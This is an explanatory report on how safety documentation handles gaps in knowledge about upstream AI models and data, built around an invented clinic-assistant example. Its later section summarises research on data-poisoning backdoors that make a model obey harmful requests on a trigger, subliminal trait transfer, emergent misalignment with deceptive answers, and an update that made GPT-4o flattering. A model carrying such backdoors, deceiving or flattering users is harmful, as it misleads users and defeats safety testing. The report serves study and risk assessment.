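# How safety documentation should represent ignorance about upstream models and data

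## What does a developer not know about a model built by someone else?

Safety documentation for an AI system records what the system consists of, how its makers tested it and why they consider it safe enough to use. The people who write it often did not build the most important part, the model. Developing a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a company that wants a tool for drafting contracts or answering patients usually builds on an existing one. It then has to account for the safety of a model whose history it knows only from other people's documents, if at all.

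An *upstream developer* is anyone who made or modified a model or dataset before the current organisation started using it. A *downstream developer* builds a system on another party's model, with or without changing the model. A company that modifies a model and publishes the result is both, because it is downstream of the first developer and upstream of its own users.

### How a model reaches an application

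A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data. This stage, called pre-training, produces a file of numbers, the *weights*, which determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Other firms may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset to bring out particular abilities, or quantise it, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model costs less to run. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists the parties involved. Data providers supply the training text, hubs such as Hugging Face and cloud services make the finished model available, other firms modify it, and app stores distribute what those firms build.

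Many parties work in the middle of this chain. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) counted 505,277 active language models from 90,351 contributors on Hugging Face at the end of 2025. Many applications also depend on a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), resellers and aggregators now route requests among dozens of such companies.

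Models can also influence one another without passing on weights, because developers use one model to write, label or filter another's training data, or to rate its answers during training. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) sorted the links between models and data into 13 kinds and traced them by hand for 15 families of models. It recorded 2,778 dependencies, with some sources nine steps away from the finished model. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) used an AI agent to do similar tracing through the public papers, code and dataset pages of four unusually well-documented releases, and found 1,060 dependencies. For example, the mathematics data for one model, SmolLM3, had gone through a filter that its makers had trained with Llama, a Meta model with its own licence conditions. Both studies could count only what developers had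 disclosed, so the true numbers are probably higher, and a short list of dependencies may only mean that the developer disclosed little.

### Why each party sees only its own part

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that each party in the chain can generally see and control only the components it manages, and that typically nobody observes all of them. They give the example of a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model drafts a reply on that basis. A passing complaint ends up as a formal report, and the model's developer cannot see the classifier that triggered it.

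A downstream developer may know too little about the underlying model to notice that a modification has weakened its safeguards, as Williams and colleagues point out. The upstream developer cannot foresee every modification or easily warn anyone about a flaw. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that no mechanism connects a model to the applications that use it, so the researchers had to combine several unconnected data sources to trace flawed models to their users.

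Some of these gaps are deliberate. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that providers have commercial and legal reasons to keep a model's ancestry opaque. But secrecy may be a less common reason than lack of time. Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face. Nearly two thirds of those who answered the question said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, and only about one in ten said the same of proprietary details about the base model. The sample is small, and people who answer a researcher's email may be less guarded than most. In other cases, even the model's own developers lack the information, as they did for several of the dependencies that Adhikesaven and colleagues recovered.

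A blank field in a document doesn't show why the information is missing, so the possible reasons need separate names. Information is *unknown to the author* when the document's author does not have it, and *withheld* when someone has it and chooses not to disclose it.

In March 2026, Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, released a model named Composer 2 without disclosing even the name of its base model. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer intercepted Cursor's outgoing requests and found an identifier for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the link, and a co-founder acknowledged that the omission was a mistake. A Cursor vice-president said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) that about a quarter of the computing effort behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own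 training. The base of the next version, Composer 2.5, is publicly known, but the data Cursor used for its additional training is not, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### An invented example: the clinic assistant

In an invented example, developer A releases an open-weight model. A describes the training data only in general terms and tests the model's safety in English. Firm B fine-tunes A's model on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model that B does not name. B reports no new safety tests. Firm C fine-tunes B's version into a messaging assistant for clinics and sees no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations.

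C now has to document the assistant's safety. It can describe its own fine-tuning and test conversations, but for everything earlier it depends on what A and B chose to publish.

### What firm C does not know

C knows only A's general description of the data A's model was trained on. C doesn't know the data's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and what others did to it along the way.

Having the model's weights does not give C this information. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model. With these, C can feed the model any text and see the probability of every possible continuation. The definition does not include training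 data, and C cannot reconstruct an inventory of the data from the weights. Adhikesaven and colleagues note that filtering, rewriting and synthetic generation leave little or no trace in a model's weights, so these steps are difficult or impossible to recover without disclosure.

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition asks for more. It requires a model to come with its training code and with enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer may describe data that it cannot share instead of releasing it. Most publicly released models do not meet this standard. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which come with code for running the model but not for training it. By contrast, the Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) published the weights and the training code,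 and identified the version of every training dataset it used, all of which are public. If A had done the same, C could look the data up.

C also lacks most of the *fine-tuning history*, the record of all training after a model's first large training run, including who did it and what data they used. C knows that B used synthetic data but not which model generated that data, and that model has its own training data and fine-tuning history. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names two basic questions about any open-weight model: which model it is and how it has been modified since its release. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 27.9% of those who publish models and 31.4% of those who reuse them had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Around four in ten of each group named undocumented base models as an obstacle. *Permissive-Washing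 in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of the models it examined declare a base model, though some of the others may have none to declare.

*Evaluation coverage* means which model versions, uses, languages, tools and hazards someone has tested, and which no one has. A tested its own version, in English. B may have tested nothing, or may have run tests without reporting them, and C cannot tell which. C's 3,000 conversations cover the right version, but only the situations C thought to include. If C repeats A's finding that the model refuses dangerous requests, it makes an *inherited claim*, a safety statement that a downstream document takes from an upstream one. A's finding was about a model C does not ship. Current audits do little to help, because auditors, as Neumann and Singh observe, mostly examine either the underlying model by itself or the finished application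 as a black box. Neither approach explains how A's safety training, B's data and C's instructions affect one another.

C may not even know which model is answering. If it runs the weights on its own machines, it can record a hash, a short string that is computed from a file and changes whenever the file does. If it rents the model from a host, it has little more than a name. Hosts often serve a quantised or otherwise converted copy under the name of the original, and even an honest host chooses the sampling settings, default instructions and software, usually without documenting them, according to *API-TAIL* (2026). *One Token Is Enough* cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which the outputs of 11 out of 31 commercial services offering Llama models did not statistically match those of Meta's published weights. A mismatch does not prove fraud, because a host's legitimate settings can also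 shift the outputs. Either way, A's test results may not describe what the host delivers to C.

Models that the original developer hosts raise the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more flattering, and reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, later sent one fixed prompt repeatedly to six OpenAI model names for two months. For each of the 69,600 answers, they recorded the code that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration behind it. The steadiest name, a dated version of the kind users commonly take to be frozen, returned 37 different codes, and the most frequent one accounted for 18.8% of its answers.

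The result shows that an outsider cannot use the code to establish that today's system is the one somebody tested. It does not show that the models became less safe or changed in a way users would notice, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code tracks, and a change of hardware might alter it without altering the model's behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim *unbound* when nobody can later recover, from the name alone, which system it was about. Such a claim may still be true of the system the testers saw.

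### The documents that have to deal with these gaps

Four kinds of document come into question for C. They overlap in content, but each answers a different question.

| Document | Question it answers | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | What is in this system, and where did each part come from? | Security and purchasing staff, and the software they use |
| System card | What is this system for, how did it do in tests, and what are its known limits? | Customers, outside researchers, the public |
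| Safety case | Why is this system safe enough for this use? | Reviewers, then the board or regulator that decides |
| Risk assessment | What harm could the system cause, how probable is it and how severe? | Managers who choose safeguards and approve deployment |

The component inventory comes from software engineering, where it is called a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. *ES-Trace* (2026) explains that an AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets, with their provenance and versions. C's inventory would have entries for B's model, A's model, and an unnamed generator.

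A system card describes a model together with its data sources, safeguards and safety tests. The older *model card* is a short document that describes one model, its uses, tests and limits. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without the rest of the car. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long system cards for their own releases. C's system card would have to describe the assistant as the clinics use it, and would rely partly on A's model card and on B's, if B wrote one.

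*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a step-by-step argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular setting and use. The developer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. Aviation and nuclear power have long used such documents. The paper covers companies that train their own models and expressly excludes firms that build products on those models. Its sketch of a safety case opens with a specification of the system that includes the amount of computation in pre-training, the source of the text and the method of fine-tuning. C could fill in hardly any of this for A's training run. *Assurance deficit* is safety engineers' term for a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a safety argument, and C would have several in the specification alone.

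The risk assessment needs estimates of both the probability of a harm and its severity. C can ask clinicians how bad a wrong answer about a drug dose would be. To estimate the probability, C has 3,000 conversations without a dangerous answer, A's results in English on an earlier version of the model, and nothing from B.

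## How much do current model cards and disclosures leave out?

To learn about an upstream model, firm C would first read its model card. On Hugging Face, a card is a text file stored with the weights. It opens with a header of machine-readable fields, such as the licence and the training datasets, followed by prose. The usual template includes sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can skip them.

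### The most popular models

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card and 425 (85%) stated a licence. Only 376 (75.2%) had content specifically about safety, and 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids.

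The number of times a model had been downloaded explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety terms its card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many such terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. A model's wide use is therefore not a reliable sign that somebody has written down its risks.

These figures are based on word matches, and the words can appear in a card for reasons unrelated to risk. Chae and colleagues searched for terms in 12 risk categories taken from guidance by NIST, the US standards institute. Any word that starts with "capabilit" counts towards the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a card that mentions a model's reasoning capabilities would match. That category was the second most common, with 256 models, but it is unlikely that half the popular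 models on Hugging Face have cards that discuss weapons. "Synthetic" counts towards abusive content, although in a model card it often refers to training data. The share of cards with useful safety information is probably well below 75.2%. Chae and colleagues also criticize many safety sections for giving only general warnings, without describing what the developer tested or how the model failed.

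*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) tried to measure depth as well. It graded 100 Hugging Face cards on whether each of 11 topics was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test scores. About 65% touched on safety evaluation, but few described it in depth. The paper does not explain how the 100 cards were chosen, so the percentages may not hold for Hugging Face as a whole. The cards also used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model, so a reader or a search program can easily miss information that is there.

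An earlier analysis of 32,111 model cards also found notable gaps in what developers wrote about limitations and evaluation (Liang and others, 2024, cited by Chae and colleagues).

Chae and colleagues also describe a "hidden heritage problem". Cards rarely disclose in any standard way that another company's model wrote training data or graded answers, or that the developer trained the model to imitate another model's answers (*distillation*). A downstream developer then cannot tell whether a model's habit of refusing certain requests comes from its own developer's decisions or from another model, or judge what else it inherited. C is in this position because the model that generated B's synthetic data is unnamed. The problem is plausible, but Chae and colleagues did not count how many of the 500 cards they surveyed conceal such an influence. They propose a card template with direct questions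 about it.

### What the largest developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a count of what companies leave out. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each discloses about its main model. One indicator covers which other models the main model derives from, including any it learned from by distillation. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed this.

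Another 34 indicators concern the data, computing power and methods behind the model. Companies earned an average of 9.2 of these points, with a median of 6. IBM earned all 34, Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned no more than three each. The table below shows each company's percentage of points in the three groups of indicators that matter most to a firm in C's position. In the table, data properties are size, languages, subject areas, outside access and whether an outsider could replicate the dataset. Facts about the model include its size, architecture and parent models.

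| Developer and model | How it acquired the data | Properties of the data | Facts about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92 | 0 | 75 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33 | 20 | 75 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17 | 20 | 75 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 20 | 75 |
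| Amazon, Nova Premier | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney, Midjourney V7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, Mistral Medium 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 31 | 15 | 38 |

The five companies that released their weights (IBM, AI21 Labs, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek) all did well on facts about the model, many of which anyone can read from the released files. Only IBM and AI21 Labs disclosed much about where the data came from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

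IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can answer these questions. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that mainly sell to other businesses averaged about five times as many upstream points as the other nine, perhaps because their customers ask for this information.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators, made some of the others stricter and added new companies. Individual cases are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2025 scores describe models that were current in May 2025, which the companies have since replaced.

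Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk evaluations when they released their models. None disclosed how much its test questions overlap with its training data, so a firm that builds on one of these models cannot tell whether a good test score means the model solved the problems or was trained on the answers.

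A high transparency score may depend little on what a developer discloses about upstream models and data. Mamirov and colleagues also built an automated system that searches the web for documentation of 50 models and has three language models vote on how complete it is. It gave xAI around 80%, one of the highest scores for any developer, while Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100. The two teams scored different sets of models and also used different criteria. The automated system gives 45 of its 100 points for safety evaluations and critical risks, 15 for data and one for the models that a model depends on, so a developer could score very well while telling C almost nothing about where the model came from.

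### Products built on other companies' models

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers products further down the chain, closer to C's own. It examines 30 widely used AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps. Nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in material public by the end of 2025, and invited the companies to correct the results.

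A review of 30 AI agents found no information for 227 of its 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%). Agents for business workflows had the highest share of these 240 fields empty, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no public internal safety results and 23 had no public information about outside testing.

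Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system cards, and all four come from companies that also make the underlying model. Customers of the other agents have at best the model developer's card, which covers the model but not the product's tools, memory and permissions. Staufer and colleagues warn that such documents may give buyers and regulators false assurance.

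A completed field can also disclose very little. HubSpot, whose Breeze agents run on OpenAI models, discloses that a security firm tried to break into the product, but not what methods the firm used or what it found. A simple tally of disclosures would count this as outside testing.

### How facts get lost along the chain

A licence is one of the easiest facts to pass on, because most developers choose a standard one and can state it in a few characters. Researchers can therefore track licences across many models to see how reliably a simple fact is passed on. Fine-tuning histories are probably passed on less reliably, because they are much longer and have no standard form.

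Many models have no licence to pass on. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found licences for almost 650,000 of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, or about 38%. The share was 85% in Chae and colleagues' top 500, so popular models are better documented than average, though popularity makes no difference within that group.

Where licences do exist, their restrictions mostly disappear as one model is derived from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared models with the models they derive from, and ranked licences so that 84% of the changes ran down the ranking. Seven of the eight licences at the top were commercial or otherwise restrictive. Restrictions can also disappear when a programmer builds a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a permissive licence replaced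 restrictive terms in 35.5% of such steps.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. It linked datasets to models through the fields that developers fill in on Hugging Face, and found the applications by searching for code that calls the models. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model trained on it still carried a definite licence 88.8% of the time.

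One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that 1,656 of the applications use. Its licence, Apache 2.0, permits almost any use. But of the 21 datasets its developers list, nine have no declared licence and three require anyone who builds on them to keep the same terms. A programmer who checks only the model's licence would not learn about either problem.

Among the chains in which every item stated a licence, permissive terms were kept from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category of licence that imposes obligations was kept less than 7% of the time. Some of those obligations concern safety, since certain licences written for AI models forbid uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence of this kind, and 314 of the 321 applications that use it and state their own licence had dropped the terms. If developer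 A's licence had ruled out medical use and firm B had published its version of the model under Apache 2.0, firm C could build its clinic assistant without learning that A considered the model unsuitable.

These figures are limited because Jewitt and colleagues could trace only models whose developers name their training data (7.1% of those on Hugging Face) and concentrated on popular ones. They also counted the entry "other" as no licence, which may overstate the gaps. A change of licence is not always a breach, since it is often unclear whether a dataset's terms bind a model trained on it, but later users lose the information either way.

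Software can guess some of what is missing. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the fields for licence and for method of modification were empty. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file, which is needed to load the model. With the predictions filled in, the number of chains of derived models in which they could follow every modification rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning became the most common pattern. That suggests developers often fine-tune a model without recording it. But the classifiers always give an answer, even for a model with no known relatives, so a filled field is only a prediction. The predictions also don't show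 who did the fine-tuning or what data they used.

### Why a blank is hard to interpret

All these studies measure what the public can find, not what developers know. Sometimes the information exists but the card doesn't mention it. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models on its website, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their first scores, the companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 of the 100 answers, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. A good part of the apparent nondisclosure was information that the researchers had missed or that the company had not stated clearly.

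Staufer and colleagues dealt with this by using two entries. "None found" means they found no public information, and "None" means they confirmed the thing does not exist. The companies seldom helped them tell the two apart, because only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments.

Neither entry shows whether a developer lacks a fact or is withholding it. The transparency index, however, gives a company the point if it states that it lacks the information and names the party that has it, such as a cloud provider with the energy-use figures. It generally also gives the point if the company makes clear that a contract forbids disclosure. IBM and Writer, for instance, disclose that they lack information from their customers about how much people use their models and for what. But a company that gives no explanation gets a zero, whether it is withholding the information or never recorded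 it.

Outsiders can sometimes find out whether information missing from a disclosure was withheld or unknown. For example, a developer identified the base model of Composer 2, and Cursor acknowledged leaving it out. C has no such evidence about the model that generated B's synthetic data, so it cannot tell whether B is withholding the name or never recorded it.

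## What can missing training records hide, and can later tests reveal it?

Firm C cannot see what data developer A trained on, which model generated firm B's synthetic data, or what earlier fine-tuning did to the model's safeguards. Researchers study how much such gaps matter by building models with a known flaw in their history and testing what effect, if any, it has on the finished model.

### Poisoned training data

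Developers take much of their pre-training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can use this to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

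Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

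Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the problem.

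It is less clear that a backdoor in A's pre-training data would survive all the later training and reach C. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive realistic safety training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. The models they pre-trained were also much smaller than today's leading ones. Other evidence is mixed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a different kind of poisoning, which makes a model favour one of two named entities without any trigger. Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. In contrast, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, though they did not insert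 theirs during pre-training.

A's general description of its data could not reveal 250 documents in a collection of this size. A complete inventory would not mark them as malicious either, but if somebody later discovered poisoned pages in a public dataset, C could use it to check whether A had trained on that version.

### Synthetic data from an unnamed model

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers. They then fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the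 remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and for some animals in a Qwen model. They concluded that it requires the teacher and student to share a base model.

A list of the dataset's contents, such as "10,000 sequences of three-digit numbers", could be accurate and complete but still miss this risk. The risk depends on which model generated the numbers, what instructions it had and whether it is related to the student. C's assistant is more exposed if B generated its data with a relative of A's model than with an unrelated model, and C does not know which B used.

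Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues saw it only with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged, so they considered it a side effect of LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but chose the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for each adapter size. They found that smaller adapters passed the trait to the student more strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat 87% of the time with the smallest adapter and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the trait, but it needed vastly more data. B's choice of training method may therefore matter as much as its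 choice of generator.

Transfer can also happen without a shared base model, though it is much rarer and usually weaker. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using models with 160 million parameters. It counted a transfer when a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a comparison group did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of only 0.8 points. There were exceptions, including one student whose probability rose by 61 points.

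Even if B named the generator, C could not settle the matter by testing it. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that expressed the preference in the first person and others on third-person versions. The teachers trained on first-person documents had a stronger preference but passed on less of it. Tang and colleagues conclude that predicting what a teacher passes on requires examining the teacher's own training data, which in C's case is one step further upstream.

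These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences and do not show that every trait can spread this way. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard procedure worked in only one of four models and failed to pass on a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. But the effect extends beyond numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new kinds of fine-tuning task tested with one Qwen model.

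Readers have a better chance of finding a hidden trait when the synthetic data is ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answered everyday requests, and a filter removed every answer that seemed to reflect the preference. The student still picked up the preference, even when its base model differed from the teacher's, but people and language models could often find subtle traces of it when they read the data afterwards. B could make this check, but C could not because it does not have B's data.

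The conditions of a test can also hide a trait. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, starting every training example with the same default instruction. With that instruction in place, the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in up to about 50% of its answers. The figure was about 20% with a different instruction and about 13% with none, compared with 9% before fine-tuning. If C tests the assistant with one set of instructions and a clinic later changes them, the results may no longer apply.

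### Earlier fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

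*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the exact rates change substantially with the judge or cut-off score used to classify misalignment, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers also disagree about why the effect spreads so widely. A developer therefore cannot yet predict from a description of a dataset whether it will cause the problem.

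Harmless data can also make a model less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes fine-tuning two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on school mathematics problems, on film reviews and on code. In each case, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often afterwards.

For firm C, the most relevant evidence concerns medical models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) used simulated conversations in Japanese to compare two medical models with the general Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. But medical fine-tuning does not always reduce safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety consistently improved in one family of medical models, UltraMedical, and got worse in three others. In a fifth, the effect depended on model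 size.

C therefore cannot assume that A's claim that the model refuses dangerous requests still holds, or that it no longer does, so C has to test its own version. A test can reveal a broad loss of safeguards even if C doesn't know the cause, provided that C asks questions that would expose the loss. A fine-tuning history would help C choose those questions. For example, if C knew that B's data contained financial advice, it could check the assistant for bad advice on other subjects.

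### Overlap between training and test data

When a model has trained on the questions in a test, or on close copies of them, its score may overstate its ability. Developers call this *contamination*.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of contamination by deliberately training a model on test questions. It fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of every question in six math and science tests. The clean copy averaged 42.47% on the six tests, and the contaminated copy averaged 53.27%. On two of the tests, the contaminated copy also beat a third copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

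Contamination does less harm to comparisons between models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) estimated contamination for 47 public models and found that it raised most scores by similar amounts, so the ranking rarely changed. The exceptions were detectable. Published scores are therefore still of some use if C wants to know which of two base models is better at answering medical questions, but if C's safety argument depends on a model answering at least 95% of questions correctly, an inflated score could hide a failure to meet that threshold.

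C can largely avoid the problem in its own tests by writing new questions, keeping them private and never training on them. But this doesn't correct A's published results, because only A can compare its test questions with its training data.

### What 3,000 clean conversations show

C saw no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer in a proportion *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent. Each conversation is then safe with probability 1 − *p*, so all 3,000 are safe with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

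This probability shrinks as *p* grows. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which the result would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 3,000 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. The same steps give an upper bound of about 3/*n* for any large number of trials, *n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

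C can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one conversation in 1,000 leads to a dangerous answer. If the clinics hold 50,000 conversations a month, there could still be up to 50 dangerous answers a month. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, C would need 300,000 conversations without a failure.

The bound also depends on assumptions that C may not meet:

- The trials must be independent. If C wrote 300 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, and all ten versions of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, C really has about 300 trials and a bound of 1%.
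- C must recognise every failure. If its reviewers notice only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 0.2%.
- The tests must resemble real use. If C wrote them all in English and a third of the patients write in Spanish, the bound does not cover those patients.

A backdoor violates the last assumption, and C cannot fix this by writing more realistic tests. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one message in a million, and each test conversation contains one patient message. The probability that the trigger appears in any of the 3,000 tests is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. In the other 99.7% of cases, C's tests give no information about the backdoor. C would need about three million messages for a 95% chance of including the trigger.

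If the clinics receive a million messages a month, there is about a 63% chance that at least one message in the first month contains the trigger. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it at any time. C's system card should therefore give the 0.1% bound together with the range of situations tested, and its risk assessment has to count hidden triggers separately.

### Finding out where a model came from

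One part of a model's history that tests can recover fairly well is which model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that checks for this resemblance by comparing samples from the same positions in two models' files. For a typical small model, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes.

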